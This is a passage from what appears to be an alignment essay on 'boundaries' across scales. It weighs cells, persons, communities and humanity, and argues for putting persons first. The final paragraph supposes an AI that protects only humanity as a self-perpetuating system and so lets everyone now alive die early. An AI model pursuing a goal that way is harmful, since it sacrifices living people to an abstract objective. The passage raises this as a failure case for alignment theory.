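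A scale-relative realist can accept that all these boundaries are real and still not know which to respect. Counting violations doesn't help, because a human body contains some thirty trillion cells, and if each counted equally, the cells would always outweigh the patient. Lakin's apparent reply to the commenter, prompted by the example of killing Hitler in 1940, discusses minimising *net* violations but raises the concern that this comes very close to utilitarianism. Minimising net violations would also require a weight for each kind of boundary.

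The simplest addition is to put persons first, above both their cells and their communities. This gives the answer most people would want in the first two rows, and the one many of us would want in the third. It also removes some apparent conflicts between scales. A quarantine, for example, protects other people from infection, so the conflict is between persons rather than between a town and the traveller who wants to leave it. Other conflicts remain, such as when a small language community ends because its members freely move away. Nobody has crossed any member's boundary, but some people would think that something with a claim to protection had been lost.

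The priority of persons comes from a view about whose interests count, and it doesn't determine who may open a boundary that many people share. Bailey has one decision rule, but a country's government may invite in foreign troops and horrify half the population. An AI seeking the country's consent would have to know whether the government's answer was enough. A community could settle this by assigning rights, much as the pragmatic view of personhood suggests, but the AI would then be respecting the community's decision about the boundary rather than the boundary itself.

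The order of priority matters most at the largest scale. Critch writes that we want "the living system called humanity" to perpetuate its own existence, and that we want AI to respect this. A beehive perpetuates itself even though each worker dies within weeks or months. An AI that protected humanity in this sense, with no separate instruction about persons, could let everyone now alive die early as long as others replaced them.
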